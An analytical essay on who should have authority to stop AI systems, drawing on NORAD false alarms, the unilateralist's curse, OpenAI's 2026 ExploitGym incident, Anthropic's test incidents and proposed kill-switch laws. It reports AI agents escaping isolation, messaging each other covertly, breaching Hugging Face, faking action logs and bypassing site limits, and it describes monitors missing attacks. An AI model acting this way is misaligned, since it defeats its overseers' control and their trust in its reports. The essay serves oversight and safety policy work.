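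Sah and Stiglitz expect a hierarchy to be slowest, because each level waits for the one below, and a committee to be fastest, because its members evaluate a project at the same time. Their ranking leaves out the time members spend talking to one another. If an alarm comes at three in the morning, reaching the members could also take longer than the vote.

### The unilateralist's curse

People who share a power and all mean well will still use it too often if each acts on their own judgement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. In its model, each person estimates the value of an action with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive, so the highest estimate determines whether the action happens. If the action's true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero,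 each person has a 16 per cent chance of thinking it worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 per cent.

The curse also arises when any one person can block something, so it applies to stopping a system as well as to launching a weapon. It is milder for actions that people can undo, though they still waste effort and may repeatedly stop and restart the system against each other's wishes.

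Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing information, taking a vote, or following an existing institution that settles who decides. People who cannot communicate can demand stronger evidence before acting. Under the paper's assumptions, each person should act only if their estimate of the action's value exceeds 0.54 standard deviations in a group of two, or 1 standard deviation in a group of four. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, argues that the unilateralist's curse is not a flaw in collective action as such, since people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously.

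Such caution makes sense only if the others are looking at the same alarm. An engineer alone on a night shift should not hold back just because six sleeping colleagues have not stopped the system.

Historical cases are difficult for the theory. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against. They concede that a rule of deferring to the group might not have done more good than harm over the centuries, a concession that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. They respond partly that successful mavericks are easier to remember than failed ones. They also argue that pressure to conform may have made people act too rarely, so that the curse brought them closer to acting as often as they should. The same could be true in a company where stopping a profitable system is bad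 for an engineer's career, and giving more people the power to stop it might offset their existing reluctance.

### When everyone receives the same false report

All the calculations for seven people assume that they make their mistakes independently. If half of each person's 1 per cent risk came from a false report that both members of a pair would receive and believe, the pair would err about 0.5 per cent of the time, 50 times the 0.01 per cent calculated for independent errors. Shared errors also bring the results of an any-one-can-stop rule closer to those of one person deciding alone. If all seven always reacted alike, false stops would fall from 30 per cent to 5 per cent, but the group would miss as many real threats as one person would.

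The alarm of November 1979 shows how a shared error can spread. A test scenario of a mass Soviet attack got into the live warning display at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air and missile defence command, and spread automatically to other command centres. Robert Gates, a former White House aide, wrote in his memoirs that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by telephone that 250 missiles were coming, and then that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches.

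Separate evidence exposed the error. According to the defence secretary's account to Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon could also see data straight from the satellites and radars. They noticed discrepancies within a minute, and a conference judged the warning false in under six. The satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor and the radars track the missile, so one natural event is unlikely to fool both. A second source of evidence can therefore guard against error better than a second person looking at the first source.

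AI monitors may share errors too. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. On a scale where 1 means the models err together, the estimated correlation of errors was about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. It was typically close to 1 between repeated runs of the same model, so asking one model three times gained almost nothing. Under their simplified theory, if a single model is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote of infinitely many models would still make 21 to 90 per cent as many errors as that model.

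Li and Hai show that a unanimous vote to approve may be weaker evidence than a slightly divided one if models are more prone to shared errors on bad cases than on good ones. Disagreement helped the command posts in June 1980, when a faulty chip was putting random 2s into NORAD's messages. Because the posts saw different numbers of missiles, they soon realised that something was wrong with the data.

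Voting is still worthwhile when errors are correlated. When Li and Hai set the number of votes required according to the loss from each of the two errors, the committees' average loss fell from 60.25 under majority rule to 52.50, even though this calculation treated errors as independent. Allowing for correlation lowered it only slightly more, to 50.77, so most of the gain on these tasks came from working out which error was worse.

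### Deciders with something to lose

The model also assumes that deciders weigh the harms correctly. Leaving delay aside, a decider who does so would act whenever the chance that the alarm was real exceeded W/(W + L), which is about 1 per cent when W is 10. If managers complain so much about lost work that the engineer treats a mistaken stop as ten times worse than it is, the engineer will wait until the chance reaches 9 per cent and will miss more real threats. Fear of missing a real threat lowers the threshold instead, as it may have done for American captains after the attack on the Stark.

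Headquarters may be more biased than the engineer, because a pause could make it lose a sale or miss a deadline. If this bias made the committee miss as many threats as the engineer does, the engineer should decide when W is at most about 104, instead of 62. Adding voters helps only if their biases differ. Bostrom and colleagues expect a majority vote to reduce bias when individual biases are at least partly independent, but seven people whose bonuses depend on the same product launch probably lean the same way.

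### Alarms that people stop believing

After many false alarms, people may stop taking them seriously. The 3,703 routine conferences in 1979 and 1980 came to about seven a day. After the November alarm, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he was disturbed by the "complacency" about handling them.

In the model, this complacency raises m. If the engineer missed 32 per cent of real threats instead of 20 per cent, the conditional rule would be better even if a false stop caused no harm. Giving seven people the power to stop the system could therefore weaken the case for letting any of them use it, if frequent false stops led them all to ignore the alarm.

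Making the alarm less sensitive would reduce false stops, but it might also hide a real threat. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem" for the missile warning system. They also worried about an attack that followed a burst of bad data. In June 1980 the officers on duty recognised the error within minutes, but there "seemed to be an air of confusion" while they looked for its source, and the senators were not sure the officers would have recognised a real attack if one had begun then.

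## Giving staff on duty the power to stop an AI system

Between late May and 19 July 2026, staff at OpenAI had four chances to stop AI models that were getting around the limits set for them in training and tests. They stopped the tests for good only at the fourth, about a week after the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents, with each copy using software tools to carry out a long task on its own. Most of the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they used a shared store of software packages to get online and leave each other messages.

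Nearly everything known about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI itself. On 26 August it published a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report.

### Four chances to stop

In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the later security incident did not know about the board, so either the team told no one else or the significance of what it saw was lost as the report was passed on. The agents were in training then, and a researcher might easily have taken their behaviour for an odd shortcut instead of a breach. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which suggests the team had no obvious person to tell.

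On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about a scan for open connections inside the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package store as a message board and to move through the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required".

The on-call staff had most of the important facts. They apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before, since responders found the evidence for that only in July. But a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so the alarm probably looked like a sign that the test was working. The word "advised" also leaves open who could have stopped the run. The on-call staff may have been able only to give advice, or they may have had the authority to stop it and seen no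 reason to use it. OpenAI later committed to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, so the staff may not have been sure who had the authority either.

The agents' activity knocked out the package store late on 4 July. Staff opened a security incident the next day and found unauthorised accounts and signs that an intruder had full control of the store. They took it offline the same day, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Staff had the authority to act on the infrastructure and were willing to use it. But cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

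Mission command depends on shared understanding, but in July on-call responders and the leaders in charge of detection and response had no shared view of what the signs meant. The responders had identified the message board eight days before the incident, yet the leaders did not know it existed or see why communication between agents mattered. The leaders seem to have treated the episode as a break-in through faulty software, which a repair would end. Someone who had compared the May and June observations with the July ones might have concluded that the agents would look for another way out.

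On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual use of the store's credentials at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of the machine running the store. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not connect its models with that break-in until 20 July, so the responders who stopped the runs were acting on what they could see inside their own network.

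They may also have lacked a quick way to stop everything. OpenAI fully blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July it found another version still running. It is now building a tool to halt tests across the company by model or type of task. Without such a tool, a responder with the authority to stop the tests may be able to stop only some of them.

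OpenAI admits a mistake in its blog post, which says some of the early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response. Its technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

No published evidence suggests that anyone asked to stop a run and was refused. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, so no product launch depended directly on the tests. But a company has little reason to disclose such a refusal, and outsiders have had almost no chance to look for one.

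### What outsiders could check

In a letter of 2 September to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Representative Greg Casar (2026) called the company's answers to his earlier questions "insufficient". He wrote that its own security systems had raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July, and that it had let the tests continue each time. In July, the tests actually stopped for two days of repairs before resuming. He wanted the agents' logs, which OpenAI had not released. He also asked about reports that staff had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, which OpenAI had not confirmed or denied in any document.

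Casar was not satisfied with the independent inquiry that OpenAI had allowed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and Casar described the arrangement as "supervised access" for "hand-picked investigators". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses most of the weaknesses he listed. OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the published text. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

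Some of this is less damaging than it sounds. OpenAI first offered two days, then invited the investigators back twice, partly to fix gaps they had complained about. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. METR also states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

The inquiry's scope is a bigger problem for studying stop decisions. It covered what the agents did and why, but not OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies, and its dates excluded both the warning in May and the slow stop on 19 July. The judgement of 27 June fell within those dates, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later. Nobody independent has reported on what the on-call staff knew on 27 June, whom they advised, or whether anyone disagreed. The Decoder's *After Hugging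 Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's case for a fuller inquiry, which could take weeks or months. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Axios, and may learn more than METR could.

### The 30-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI adopted a rule for the most severe alerts about its models. Once paged, responders have 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, they are "expected to pause the relevant activity". A person still has to order the pause. A company could set each of the rule's four parts differently.

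**The trigger** is an alert from software that reads a model's actions and its written reasoning (its chain of thought). OpenAI gives the violation of a critical security boundary as an example of the most severe kind. It was not running these monitors on the tests in July, but estimates that its present system would have caught the activity and paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI has since used the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this sort of behaviour, so the estimate is a poor guide to how they would do with something new. Agents may also try to deceive the monitors. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained faked records of the agents' actions, all on a small scale, though OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see.

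The first sign in May came from people, and the alarms of 27 June and 19 July came from ordinary security tools. OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule in connection with alerts from the reasoning monitors. It is drafting a wider protocol to cover security signals and employees' concerns. Until staff know which of those trigger the 30-minute rule, a repeat of 27 June could still end in the same advice.

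The safety, security and research staff who are paged can end the experiment at any point without asking a superior. But OpenAI pages several teams, and in August it had not yet decided who has the final word if they disagree.

**The default** changes the most. On 27 June the staff asked whether they had to stop the run and concluded that they did not. Under the new rule, they would have to ask whether they could show that the alarm was false. The alarm was not false, since agents were scanning the network. If the alert had counted as most severe, the rule would have called for a pause two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

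The rule would be safer if "false positive" meant only that the reported event had not happened. Otherwise, a responder who believes that hacking is the point of the test might clear an accurate alert because the activity seems harmless. Whether a real event matters is harder to judge, and staff can take their time deciding while the run is paused.

**The time limit** starts when staff are paged. OpenAI's goal is to notify them within 30 minutes after a monitor flags the activity, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. That would have been quick enough on 19 July, when the alert came at 12:03. A pause would have come by 13:03 at the latest, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets. An hour may be too long for faster systems, and OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

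### How it differs from the military rules

| | 30-minute rule | Eisenhower's predelegation | Command by negation | US rules of engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An alert in the most severe class | A major attack, with clearly no time to reach the president | A threat within the subordinate's assigned job | A hostile act or hostile intent |
| Who acts | The responders who receive the page | Named senior commanders | The warfare commander | The unit commander |
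| What happens in doubt | Responders pause the activity | The commander asks the president | The subordinate acts unless a superior objects | The commander judges whether the threat is real |
| Time limit | 30 minutes from the page | None, but the authority lapses when contact returns | A superior can object until the weapon fires | None, but force must end when the threat does |

Eisenhower put the burden of proof on the commander who wanted to act, whereas OpenAI puts it on the responder who wants to let the activity continue. Both choices make sense given the consequences of a mistake, because nobody can undo a nuclear strike but staff can restart a paused test the same afternoon. OpenAI's responders may also act alone even when they can reach their superiors, which avoids the problem that unreliable communication lines created in the Pacific.

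Command by negation is the closest parallel to OpenAI's rule, though under OpenAI's rule evidence, rather than a superior's objection, is needed to prevent the action. The two also differ when nobody responds. The warfare officer can still fire if the captain says nothing, whereas the AI system keeps running if the responder does not respond.

OpenAI's rule, like the American rules on self-defence, makes action a duty as well as a right. A responder who neither clears a severe alert nor pauses the system fails to do what the company expects. But rules of engagement also include steps short of firing, such as the warning that the crew of the Stark sent too late. For lesser alerts, responders could likewise cut an agent's network access or slow it down while they investigate. OpenAI says it is building towards tiered responses like these.

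### A mistake that nobody saw for ten weeks

Staff with the power to stop a system cannot use it if nothing alerts them to a problem. On the night of 18 July, the day before OpenAI's responders stopped ExploitGym, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to detectives, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

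Anthropic had asked the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but not filling in forms. Like the lists of hostile signs in rules of engagement, this list could not cover every case. A statement of purpose, such as that the exercise should have no effect on anyone outside the company, might have covered filling in forms.

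The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). In others, models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact. It briefed the White House and notified the agencies.

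Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This decision came from the centre, and nobody on a night shift could have dealt with the problem in the same way. A model with no live connection cannot file a false police report, even if monitoring is poor. The drawback is that tests become less like real use, in which models do have web access.

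Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard, a program that blocks an action and ends the task before alerting a human. The program looks for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It would probably have missed the tip, because the model was supposed to be on the web and was using an ordinary form. To catch cases like that, a company needs people who regularly read what its models have done, as well as people who answer alarms.

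### Naming one holder

If several people receive the same alert, each may assume that another will deal with it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in teams of AI agents and tested ways to prevent it.

In the main experiment, a project manager and eight coders, all copies of one model, had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers ran it with five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically about 30 times for each model and arrangement. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The test set had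 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so even a program that treated only the 27 cases needed to meet the safety goal would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, and the experiment measured which one they gave up.

A single agent usually favoured safety more than a team did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

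The researchers then had the manager name one coder as safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file, including those written by other coders. Averaged over the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points compared with an ordinary team, enough to close the gap with a single agent. The gain was 32 points when the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, and 15 points with the document alone. A lead without a document had uneven results on two of the models, so using both was more dependable.

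Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager or having agents review one another's work. OpenAI's difficulties in May and June looked rather like the problem with reporting to a manager, because observations had to be passed up the hierarchy before anyone would act on them.

Srinivasan and colleagues also had another model read the transcripts to see why teams did worse. In the Mythos Preview runs, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the difference between teams and single agents, and for 76 per cent of the gain from a safety lead. The document seems to have worked by making every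 coder a little more cautious instead.

The earlier calculation for seven people who can each stop a system assumed that each watches as carefully as a person would alone. If each watches less carefully because the others are there, the group may miss threats that a single named person would have caught. A company can get some of the benefits of both arrangements by letting anyone stop a run while making one person on each shift accountable for deciding whether to stop it.

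The experiment is limited evidence. Its subjects were AI agents, and the lead had the power to repair a program, not to halt one over colleagues' objections. All the models came from Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, a safety lead alone helped only inconsistently, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. In a third set of tasks, the teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. The researchers put an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation, with explicit authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, the model that had shown the clearest gap, teams with this lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent.

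### False stops and pressure to carry on

Under the 30-minute rule, OpenAI will sometimes stop work unnecessarily. Suppose its monitors send ten severe alerts a month, nine of them false, and responders can clear six of those nine within half an hour. They will then order three needless pauses. If each lasts four hours, the affected tests lose 12 hours a month. That is a small loss from mistaken stops, which in the earlier model favours letting the person on duty decide.

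The larger the system or training run they stop, the higher the cost. Pausing a major training run can leave a huge number of expensive chips idle. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks that summer, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes as its first pause over safety concerns. The company's policy had committed it to pausing after it rated an unreleased model, Astra, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI writes that its work to secure research after the incident came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". An engineer paged at night will know roughly what such a delay costs and may know which executive is waiting for the results.

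A fixed default protects that engineer to some extent. Whoever wants to keep the run going has to explain why, so the engineer doesn't have to justify stopping it, perhaps to someone far more senior. The engineer also no longer needs to weigh the company's schedule against a small chance of disaster.

The pressure may shift to how alerts are classified and cleared, though. Managers who dislike interruptions can narrow the definition of the most severe alerts. A tired responder can declare an alert false in the 29th minute, and nobody will know whether the evidence was any good. OpenAI could guard against both by having responders write down why they cleared a severe alert and having someone outside the project read their notes. Hacking tests need extra care because they set off alarms by design. Before each test, staff could list the systems the model may attack, so that alerts about activity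 anywhere else are treated as real, whatever the test is for.

OpenAI's planned protocol covers severity levels, escalation, which teams respond and who decides, but not what happens to a responder whose pause turns out to be unnecessary. People notice what happens to whoever made the last mistake, as American captains in the Gulf may have done after the attack on the Stark. If OpenAI punished the staff who let the run continue on 27 June, their successors might pause everything, and people would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Punishing someone for a costly false stop might lead staff to go back to waiting.

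A better approach would combine a protected right with a duty, as the American rules on self-defence do. A company could promise that no pause ordered in good faith under the rule will count against the person who ordered it, and treat leaving a severe alert unresolved as a breach of duty. It could then test whether staff believe the promise by sending realistic, unannounced practice alerts, some during important runs, and counting how many responders pause.

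## Automatic shutdown and government orders to stop

If software paused a run automatically, a company would not need to worry that its responders might be afraid to pause it. OpenAI says its "end goal" is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with milder responses to lesser ones. In September 2026 it told two members of Congress that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

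A government can also take the decision away from the company. In June 2026, an order from the US commerce secretary led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for nearly three weeks.

### What designers settle in advance

A shutdown program can only apply decisions its designers made earlier. They have to choose which signal triggers it, how strong that signal must be, how much to shut down, and how the system restarts.

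A responder who gets an alert about network scanning can look up the test's purpose and which machines the model may attack, but a program can take this into account only if someone has already entered the list of permitted machines.

Anthropic already uses automatic stops on a small scale. Its classifiers, AI programs that watch a larger model's conversations, block single requests that look like attempts to get help with a cyberattack. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. The company made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5, one of the two models it withdrew in June, than for any earlier model. A blocked request goes to an older model, so a false alarm may only mean that the user gets a weaker answer. The same margin would be much harder to justify for a program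 that shuts down the whole model, because each false alarm would cut off every user.

A shutdown can also be too narrow. Stopping one of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would have left its discoveries on the message board for the others. A halted agent may also have left stolen passwords or a working exploit on someone else's network. TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company, told Computer Weekly that a kill switch therefore has to reach "what the agent can do and touch" (*US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*). Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" of this kind, which targets the resources agents need to operate.

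The designers must also decide whether the system restarts by itself once the signal clears or waits for a person to restart it. An automatic restart would be risky if the agent could resume what it was doing.

### False alarms, missed signals and misuse

The earlier model of an engineer and a committee gives a rough idea of when to leave the engineer out. Suppose a program stops the system immediately at every alarm. It never dismisses a real alarm, but it acts on all the false ones, so its expected loss is 0.9W, compared with 20.4 + 0.27W for the engineer. The program's expected loss is lower if W, the loss from a mistaken stop, is less than about 32 units.

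Speed contributes little to this result. The engineer's half-hour delay accounts for 0.4 of the 20.4 units, and the rest comes from real threats that the engineer wrongly dismisses. If a real threat did 1,000 units of harm an hour instead of 10, the program would be the better choice for any W up to about 95.

A more selective program would cause fewer false stops, but its designers would be making the engineer's judgement in advance. They could take weeks over it, replay old incidents and ask colleagues to find faults, without holding up an expensive run. But a program with a bad threshold will repeat its error until someone changes it, perhaps on many systems at once, while an engineer who misjudges one alarm may get the next one right. Soviet leaders never adopted the automatic mode that officials discussed for Perimeter, in which one false alarm could have started a nuclear war.

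Missed signals may be the bigger problem for AI companies. Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks by Claude Opus 4.6. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the monitor never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time. Running the monitor repeatedly would help with the 12 attacks it sometimes caught, but probably not with the 20 it never caught. METR also spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched.

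Staff on duty depend on the same monitors, so they would miss many of these attacks too. But people sometimes notice things that don't set off an alarm, as an OpenAI team did in May 2026.

Someone who wants the system down could also set off the shutdown deliberately, for example by planting instructions on a web page that lead an agent to do something forbidden. Marlin warned that a shutdown button would be "a prize for anyone who wants to steal it, fake the order", or demand a ransom. Authentication would protect against a forged order, but not against a genuine alarm that an attacker had provoked.

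### The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that it had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

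Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the following day, a Friday. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both versions. A formal letter arrived at 5.21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. The process took about a day from Amazon's call, roughly as long as the committee took in the earlier model.

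Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter at President Trump's direction. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the models. The letter did not explicitly order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

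The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Its legal basis was a 2018 export control act and a regulation on military intelligence. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

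Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the bypass or to withdraw the model. The public evidence suggests that the order was mistaken, or at least excessive, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and the government has not published its own tests.

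The order was fast partly because few people had to agree to it. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

Its legal basis was also uncertain. For years the bureau had advised companies that letting someone use software remotely was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's answer to a user as a release of the model's technology. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June.

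The order was to last "until further notice" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). On 18 June, four members of the House sent Lutnick a letter asking what criteria he would use to lift it and "who in the administration decides whether access can be restored" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

The government had stopped the models in about a day, but it took 18 days to let them back, and several agencies had to approve their return. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, and the National Security Agency judged the company's first changes inadequate. On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding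 requests. Agency heads gave their approval one by one, Lutnick lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein called the June letter "standardless" and argued that Congress should set standards and a process for such orders. On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, who had signed the letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917. The bill was still in committee on 2 September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

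Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary of homeland security could order a company to restrict or shut down a model after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. This means any of the following, outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- the model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
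- the model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

The secretary would have to act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The bill sets no deadline for this decision and no date on which an order expires. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

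The secretary could probably let the CISA director issue orders alone. The bill has no clause on this, but the Homeland Security Act, which it would amend, generally allows the secretary to delegate functions within the department. The duty to consult the other two officials would remain.

The power would cover only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them and offer them to others. It might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the attack began in a test, which the bill exempts, and mostly involved a model OpenAI kept for internal use. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects that the testing exemption excludes the incidents that prompted the bill. That criticism is fair, although a draft with the same wording dates from 13 July, eight days before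 OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents got out, because the bill's definition of red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, requires a "controlled environment".

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had a similar power over general-purpose AI models, which can do many different kinds of task. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, it may ask a provider, "where necessary and appropriate", to meet certain legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

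The Commission must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level before it can request measures to reduce that risk. The article does not set this condition for a recall. As worded, it therefore sets a lower threshold for the most drastic measure, though the Commission would still have to justify a recall as necessary and appropriate.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission may make them binding and close the case. Article 93 does not require this dialogue or any other consultation, and it sets no time limits.

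The Commission makes the decision, and Article 93 does not provide for delegating it. The AI Office can run the dialogue, but the Act defines the office as a function of the Commission, so it is not a separate authority that could hold the power. It is not publicly known whether the Commission has used the power. The power may not cover a model that a company never puts on the market, which would again leave out the main model in the July attack.

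### Comparing the three routes

| | Staff on duty | Automatic trigger | Government order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Within 30 minutes of being paged, under OpenAI's rule | Seconds, once the signal appears | About a day in June 2026; no deadline in the bill or Article 93 |
| Information | The company's logs and knowledge of the task | Only the signals its designers chose | Intelligence and other companies' reports, but often little of the developer's own data |
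| Accountability | The responder and the company | Whoever approved the design, perhaps months earlier | A named official, though the evidence may be secret |
| Reversal | Possible within hours | Depends on the restart rule | 18 days in June 2026 |

Supporters of the bill argue that no law guarantees that a company can shut down its own models. In July, OpenAI found another version of a model still running six days after reporting that it had shut down all such work, which supports their case. Critics answer that a mandatory switch adds a weakness that attackers will exploit. CyberScoop's critic compares it to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip within a year. The comparison is weaker for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can already turn it off. Anthropic did so within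 five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter.

A sudden order to stop can also hurt businesses that rely on a model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests they keep a second model ready. The House bill would also require regulators to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version.

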